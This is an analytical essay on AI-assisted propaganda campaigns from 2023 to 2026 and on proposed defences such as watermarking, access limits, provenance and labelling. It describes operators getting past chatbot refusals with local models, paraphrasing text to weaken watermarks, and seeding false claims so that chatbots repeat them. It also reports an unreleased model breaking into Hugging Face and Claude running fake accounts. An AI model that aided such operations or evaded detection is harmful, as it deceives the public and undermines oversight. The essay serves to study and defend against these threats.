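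GoLaxy is stronger evidence for the prediction about firms for hire. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. In The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), current and former US officials said Beijing was using such companies to monitor and manipulate public opinion. An investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services.

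Detailed profiles probably wouldn't make the personas much more persuasive, since personalisation added little in the British experiments. GoLaxy's data are far richer than the data used in those experiments, so the result may not fully apply, but nobody has shown that the extra detail helps. Profiles might be more useful for deciding whom to contact, or for harassing people.

### Propaganda that reaches people through chatbots

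The 2023 forecast was mainly about using AI to write propaganda. Since then, chatbots have also become a way to deliver it. Chatbots are trained on text from the web, and many search the web before they answer. A false claim on enough websites can therefore end up in a chatbot's answer even if hardly anyone visits those sites.

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit focused on claims the network was known to spread, so the 33% figure does not apply to all answers about Russia. The chatbots may also have picked up some of these claims from other outlets.

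State media can have a similar effect without any covert operation. Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world* describes research in which major chatbots gave more favourable answers about Beijing's leadership when asked in Chinese. A government that controls much of what people publish in a language also shapes what models learn from it, whether or not it intends to.

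Getting claims into chatbot answers appeals to propagandists because the chatbot already has an audience. A user who asks a question is interested in the answer and may well trust the chatbot more than an unknown website. But the propagandist gives up a lot of control, since the chatbot may leave the claim out or mention it only to correct it.

### The campaigns of 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives a rare inside view of a large state operation. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". These operations used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Their tactics included forging documents and impersonating US officials to intimidate critics. ChatGPT refused when the user asked it to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later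 status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead.

The operators also ran Chinese models on their own machines, so they had alternatives when ChatGPT refused, as the January report had predicted. But hundreds of staff were still doing the work, so at least in this case, AI had not allowed a small team to replace a large one.

A Russian-linked campaign in Africa resembled the Alice Donovan affair. It placed long articles on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no trace of Godsin in the university's library, and his photograph matched a profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The operator sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. One of the campaign's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and others had almost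 none. But OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of 4 on the Breakout Scale because real news sites had published its articles.

Campaigns that stayed on social media did worse. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described operators who posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Most of their posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI gave the campaign its lowest rating, 1. In August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of them posting about American AI and energy policy, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *X Busts Suspected Chinese Bot Farm That Could 'Manipulate Legitimate Debate'* (2026).

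OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits commercially if their critics look like foreign agents. It did, however, acknowledge that the operators were exploiting concerns many Americans already had. Exposing even a campaign with almost no audience could make people suspicious of neighbours who sincerely oppose a data centre. Goldstein and Sastry had worried about this kind of damage to trust.

Two Russian campaigns used fake research organisations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. It apparently reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, describes the other organisation, the Social Research Center in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted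 Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the center's local employees did real research and seem not to have known they were working for Russians.

The January report suggested that a language model would save an operation like PeaceData from hiring unwitting freelancers. Six years after PeaceData, Russian operators still hired people even though they had a far better model. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, although they also used it to create fake leaked documents. Real employees can conduct interviews and answer awkward questions, which may be more useful to a front organisation than generated text.

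OpenAI rated this campaign 5, higher than any before it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian campaign in the same report placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. It received a 4, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The operators claimed in their internal reports that news outlets had picked up their stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. People who report to a boss tend to overstate their success, but OpenAI also investigated the campaigns' impact and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

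### Is distribution the real bottleneck?

This pattern fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but that producing it was never the main difficulty. False and misleading material was plentiful long before language models. Propagandists lack an attentive audience, and building one takes time, money or a reputation. People who already want to believe a claim don't need a polished version of it, and people who distrust the source will ignore one. On this view, producing a hundred times as much text might have almost no effect.

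OpenAI's February report contains a small test of the argument. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. The least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. The tweets were also worded differently, so this was not a controlled experiment, but a gap that large is hard to explain by wording alone.

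AI may still help with distribution. A regional editor is more likely to accept a fluent, original article than a clumsy or plagiarised one, and a published article reaches the outlet's existing readers. The African and Iranian campaigns both got articles published this way. The tactic is not new, since Alice Donovan used it in 2016 without AI, but AI makes it easier to repeat in many countries and languages.

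Schroeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could also automate distribution. They imagine many AI agents, each with a lasting identity and a memory of its past conversations. The agents would join online communities, build trust, coordinate their messages and adjust them to people's reactions, with little human supervision. Such a swarm could win over small groups one at a time and make a fringe opinion look widely shared, so it would not need to buy an account with 600,000 followers.

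Propagandists have already automated parts of running fake accounts. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 of them. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to real users' posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real people, but none of their posts went viral. The Chinese operators who wrote about data centres also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, but they attracted almost no audience.

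No public report has yet described a swarm that built a large following by itself. *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, a Georgetown McCourt School of Public Policy interview with DiResta and Josh Goldstein, still describes more responsive personas and adaptive trolling at scale as things AI "may enable". The technical obstacles are shrinking quickly, since models can now carry out long tasks without supervision. But platforms can still remove the accounts, and a swarm that tries to be popular has to compete for attention.

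The record is also biased because it includes only campaigns that somebody caught. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, but not what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Careless operators, such as those who publish a model's notes by mistake, are easier to find than careful ones. A campaign that reached millions of people would probably attract investigators eventually, so the missing cases are more likely to be small and slow, like a few personas that spend months in a local Facebook group. A swarm would be most useful in such cases, so the lack of known swarms is only weak evidence that nobody is trying to use one.

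## The proposed defences and what became of them

To use a language model, a propagandist needs one that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience the text can influence. In the January report, Goldstein and colleagues treated these needs as stages of a pipeline and collected ways to interrupt each one.

| Stage | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Model construction | Detectable output; models that keep to facts; limits on training data and AI chips |
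| Model access | Usage restrictions; norms about releasing models; protection against theft |
| Content dissemination | Cooperation between platforms and AI companies; proof that a person is posting; safeguards for public consultations; provenance records |
| Belief formation | Media literacy; AI tools that help readers judge what they read |

They assessed each defence by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone knows how to build the defence, leaving politics aside. Social feasibility depends on whether the law allows it, whether the organisations that would carry it out have a reason to, and whether they can act alone. Downside risk covers side effects such as censorship or a loss of privacy, and impact is how much the defence would reduce the threat. A defence that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. For example, removing all AI-written text from the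 internet would solve the problem, but nobody could do it. Warning people about AI text is easy but achieves much less.

"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" surveyed these defences but, as OpenAI noted in its summary, did not explicitly endorse or rate them. It found none that did well on all four criteria.

### Building models differently

The most reliable defence would be not to build large language models, which Goldstein and colleagues considered extremely unlikely. Failing that, developers could make the output recognisable. Researchers at Meta had done this for images with "radioactive" data, pictures altered invisibly so that any model trained on them leaves a trace in its output. The method worked even when only 1% of the training data was radioactive. A government or media company could spread such data across the web for every developer to collect. But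 that would mean secretly altering the internet on a huge scale, and nobody knew whether the method would work for text.

Text watermarking changes how the model chooses its words. In a common version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each word, and the model slightly favours one of them. A reader notices nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. Ordinary text should contain about 50%. If a text of T words contains g favoured ones, the detector calculates:

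z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. If the watermark raises the favoured share to 70%, a 600-word article contains about 420 favoured words instead of 300, so z is 9.8, which practically never happens by chance. A 30-word post contains about 21 instead of 15, so z is only 2.2, and about one in 50 human posts of that length would score at least as high. A platform that checks millions of posts can't remove accounts on such weak evidence. But 20 short posts together contain as many words as the article, so the platform could still test a suspected network of accounts by pooling their posts.

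A propagandist can weaken the watermark by having another model reword the text, or avoid it by choosing a model that doesn't add one. Detection therefore works best if every developer takes part, and Goldstein and colleagues doubted that developers would coordinate.

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

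These marks mainly help investigators. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that someone who receives an image in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only a detector can read. The law will also do little about an operator who runs an open-weight model privately and switches the watermark off.

Another proposal was to build models that keep to facts. By 2023, developers were making progress by letting models search the web and by rewarding accurate answers during training. But most successful influence operations build on something true. A model that never states a falsehood can still write a one-sided selection of facts, or a true story that someone posts under a false identity. The people behind the Chinese campaign against American data centres, for example, had little need to invent anything. Goldstein and colleagues warned that accuracy might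 even make propaganda more persuasive.

Governments could also restrict the data or the chips that developers need. Limits on collecting text from the web would hurt many legitimate businesses, as well as researchers who study influence campaigns. Chip controls were more realistic, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of both to China. Goldstein and colleagues thought the restrictions might slow the development of Chinese models, but noted that governments are often the most effective propagandists and are also the most able to get around such controls.

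Monitoring who trains large models is harder still. The report cites an estimate that training a model 200 times larger than the largest at the time would take less than 0.5% of the world's cloud computing capacity. In any case, chip controls came too late to stop Chinese propagandists from getting language models, and some now run Chinese models on their own machines.

### Restricting access

An AI company can ask customers what they want a model for, accept only trusted institutions, limit how much each customer generates, or block political requests. These restrictions cost money and put off honest customers. OpenAI at first required people to explain how they would use GPT-3, then replaced that process with a faster, more automated sign-up. Goldstein and colleagues called restricting access a collective action problem, because restrictions work only if enough companies adopt them, but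 each company can win customers by being less strict than its rivals.

Norms about releasing models face the same difficulty. AI researchers traditionally shared their work openly. OpenAI broke with this in 2019, when it delayed the full release of GPT-2, and again in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 only as a paid service. Both decisions drew serious criticism, and restricted access does concentrate power in a few companies. Other developers still began to restrict access to their models, and in 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 published joint guidelines. But if a single developer releases a good model, the others' restraint loses much of its effect, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

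This has largely happened. Good open-weight models are now easy to obtain, and Musser's estimates suggest that monitoring a slightly better model then adds little to the cost of a campaign. Preventing theft, which the report also recommended, matters only for secret models that are clearly better than the public ones.

Account bans are still useful, mainly because of what the AI company learns before it closes the account. OpenAI learned far more from the status reports on the Chinese "cyber special operations" than a social media platform could have, because a platform sees only the finished posts. ChatGPT's refusal to help plan one of the campaigns achieved less, since the campaign apparently went ahead anyway.

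### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety rules

A company could also hold back a model because it is too persuasive. OpenAI provided for this in the December 2023 first version of its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. That version graded models from "low" to "critical" on four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the model's ability to act autonomously.

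OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. The second version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and argued that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

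Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even included persuasion in its "research categories", the risks it studies but does not yet track. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research organisation, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

The evidence on persuasion so far makes the decision easier to defend, because it gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from any single model. But investigations of misuse start after a model is in use, and OpenAI no longer names a level of persuasiveness at which it would delay a release. The criteria also suit a cyberattack better than a loss of trust that builds up over years and that nobody could trace to one model.

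In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two events prompted the rewrite, and both involved hacking. A new model called Astra had come close to the critical level for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

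### Slowing distribution

Goldstein and colleagues suggested combining what social media platforms know about suspicious accounts with what AI companies know about their models' output. A platform would send an AI company posts from accounts that looked fake, and the company would search its stored model output for matches. Trivial edits defeat a search for identical text. A search for similar text is less certain, but it can still link a large campaign to a model. The method puts off fewer customers than strict checks at sign-up, and a company can make it harder to evade by keeping the details secret.

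OpenAI showed that such matching is possible when it traced the Rybar tweets to six accounts on X. But the method misses text from open-weight models and private messages on WhatsApp, and platforms with little interest in moderation are unlikely to cooperate.

Platforms could instead require proof that a person is behind each account, such as a live video, another biometric check, or occasional tests before posting. This would disrupt accounts that run unattended, such as those that publish harmless AI-written posts for weeks while an operator occasionally logs in to add a political one. It would not stop someone from pasting a model's text into a post. The swarms of AI agents that Schroeder and colleagues warn about would depend on unattended accounts, so the idea may be more useful now than in 2023.

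However, a well-funded operation can hire people to pass the tests, and passing might make a fake persona more credible. Strict identity checks would also harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

Public consultations are another weak point. Many of the comments sent to the US telecommunications regulator in 2017 used the names of real people without their knowledge. A later government audit found that at some agencies, up to 30% of the people whose email addresses accompanied comments said they had not written them. Many agencies did not ask for an email address. Checking identities would help, but every extra step discourages some real citizens. Officials who expect fakes may also stop listening to genuine comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, chose not to propose sweeping changes, partly because AI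 can also help people participate.

Provenance standards avoid the problem of detecting AI text by recording where content came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include software companies, hardware makers and publishers, has developed one. A camera or editing program attaches a record to a file, which can include when and how the file was made and any later changes. The record has a cryptographic signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the record without the signing key.

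Attaching a provenance record works for a photograph as long as the record stays with the file. It works much less well for text, because copying a paragraph from a document into a social media post leaves the record behind. Language models also produce raw text rather than signed files. Goldstein and colleagues thought tracking copied text might require changes to HTTP, the basic protocol of the web. A missing record also proves little, because older files have none. Records that identify the author could endanger anonymous speech.

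### Labels in the European Union

The AI Act requires visible labels on some published content, in addition to the hidden marks that providers must add. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the labelling duty has applied to deepfakes and certain AI-written texts since 2 August 2026. The duty is binding even though the accompanying code of practice is voluntary. A law passed in July delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

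According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content*, the duty applies to text on matters of public interest unless it has gone through human review or editorial control. The exception makes sense for a newspaper whose editor checks a story drafted with AI. But propagandists also select and edit what a model writes, and a fake news site could claim to have an editor.

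The larger weakness is that covert operators already hide who they are and have no reason to label their work honestly. The rule may still influence marketing firms that have a registered office and could lose other clients, but it can do little about a front organisation abroad.

### Preparing readers

Even a perfect filter for AI text would miss human-written propaganda, so Goldstein and colleagues also considered defences aimed at readers. They cited evidence that media literacy courses can help people tell real news from false news. Some courses teach people to recognise fake accounts by their repetition or lack of personal posts, but a language model can easily avoid both signs. Teaching people to check claims and recognise slanted writing is more durable, because it works whoever wrote the text. It helps less against a campaign that tries to bury real news under irrelevant posts.

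Warnings about AI can also add to the general distrust that many propagandists want, because people may start to dismiss their opponents as bots. A good course therefore has to teach people when to trust a source as well as when to doubt one.

Goldstein and colleagues proposed AI tools that could help readers directly by finding the background to a claim, pointing out flaws in an argument, or citing sources for their answers. They warned that such tools could be biased, and that people might choose the ones that agreed with them. Platforms might also refuse to let outside developers connect tools to their services.

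The best-known test of this idea came in 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments with 2,190 Americans in the journal *Science*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

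The result challenged the common view that facts cannot change such beliefs. The model probably succeeded in part because it could respond to each person's own evidence, which a general fact-check cannot do. But most participants still believed their theory to some degree, and the researchers had paid them to talk to the chatbot. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may never ask an AI to examine it, especially if they think the AI is politically biased. Debunkers therefore have trouble finding an audience, as propagandists do.

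### The institutions behind the defences

Goldstein and colleagues described the American response to influence operations as fractured and called for companies, researchers and government agencies to work together. Several institutions that could have done so have since closed or shrunk.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had helped produce the January report, was among them. During the 2020 election it had helped lead a project that reported false claims about voting to social media platforms. Republicans in Congress, led by Jim Jordan, accused the project of helping the government censor conservatives, and activists sued. By June 2024, the observatory's founding director had left the post and Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract. The technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that the university was winding the observatory down. Stanford denied this and said work on child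 safety and other subjects would continue. It also complained that lawsuits and congressional investigations were discouraging legitimate research.

The federal government then cut much of its own capacity to counter foreign propaganda. The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the center's successor in April 2025 and said that the office had spent millions of dollars silencing and censoring Americans.

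In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to free resources for more pressing priorities and prevent what she called further "weaponization" of the Justice Department's powers. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. She called the center redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

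The concern about censorship deserves to be taken seriously, because foreign operators often repeat opinions that citizens sincerely hold. An official who urges a platform to remove such posts may silence those citizens too. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about government pressure on platforms, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that they had the right to sue, so it did not decide whether this had happened.

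The government could have restricted contact with platforms and still kept its investigators, because exposing a foreign campaign does not require anyone to remove posts. Critics argued in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025 that foreign governments were mass-producing propaganda with AI while the United States was unprepared, according to a summary by Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog. With fewer government investigators, more of the work falls to AI companies, which can see how people use their own models but cannot compel anyone else to provide evidence.
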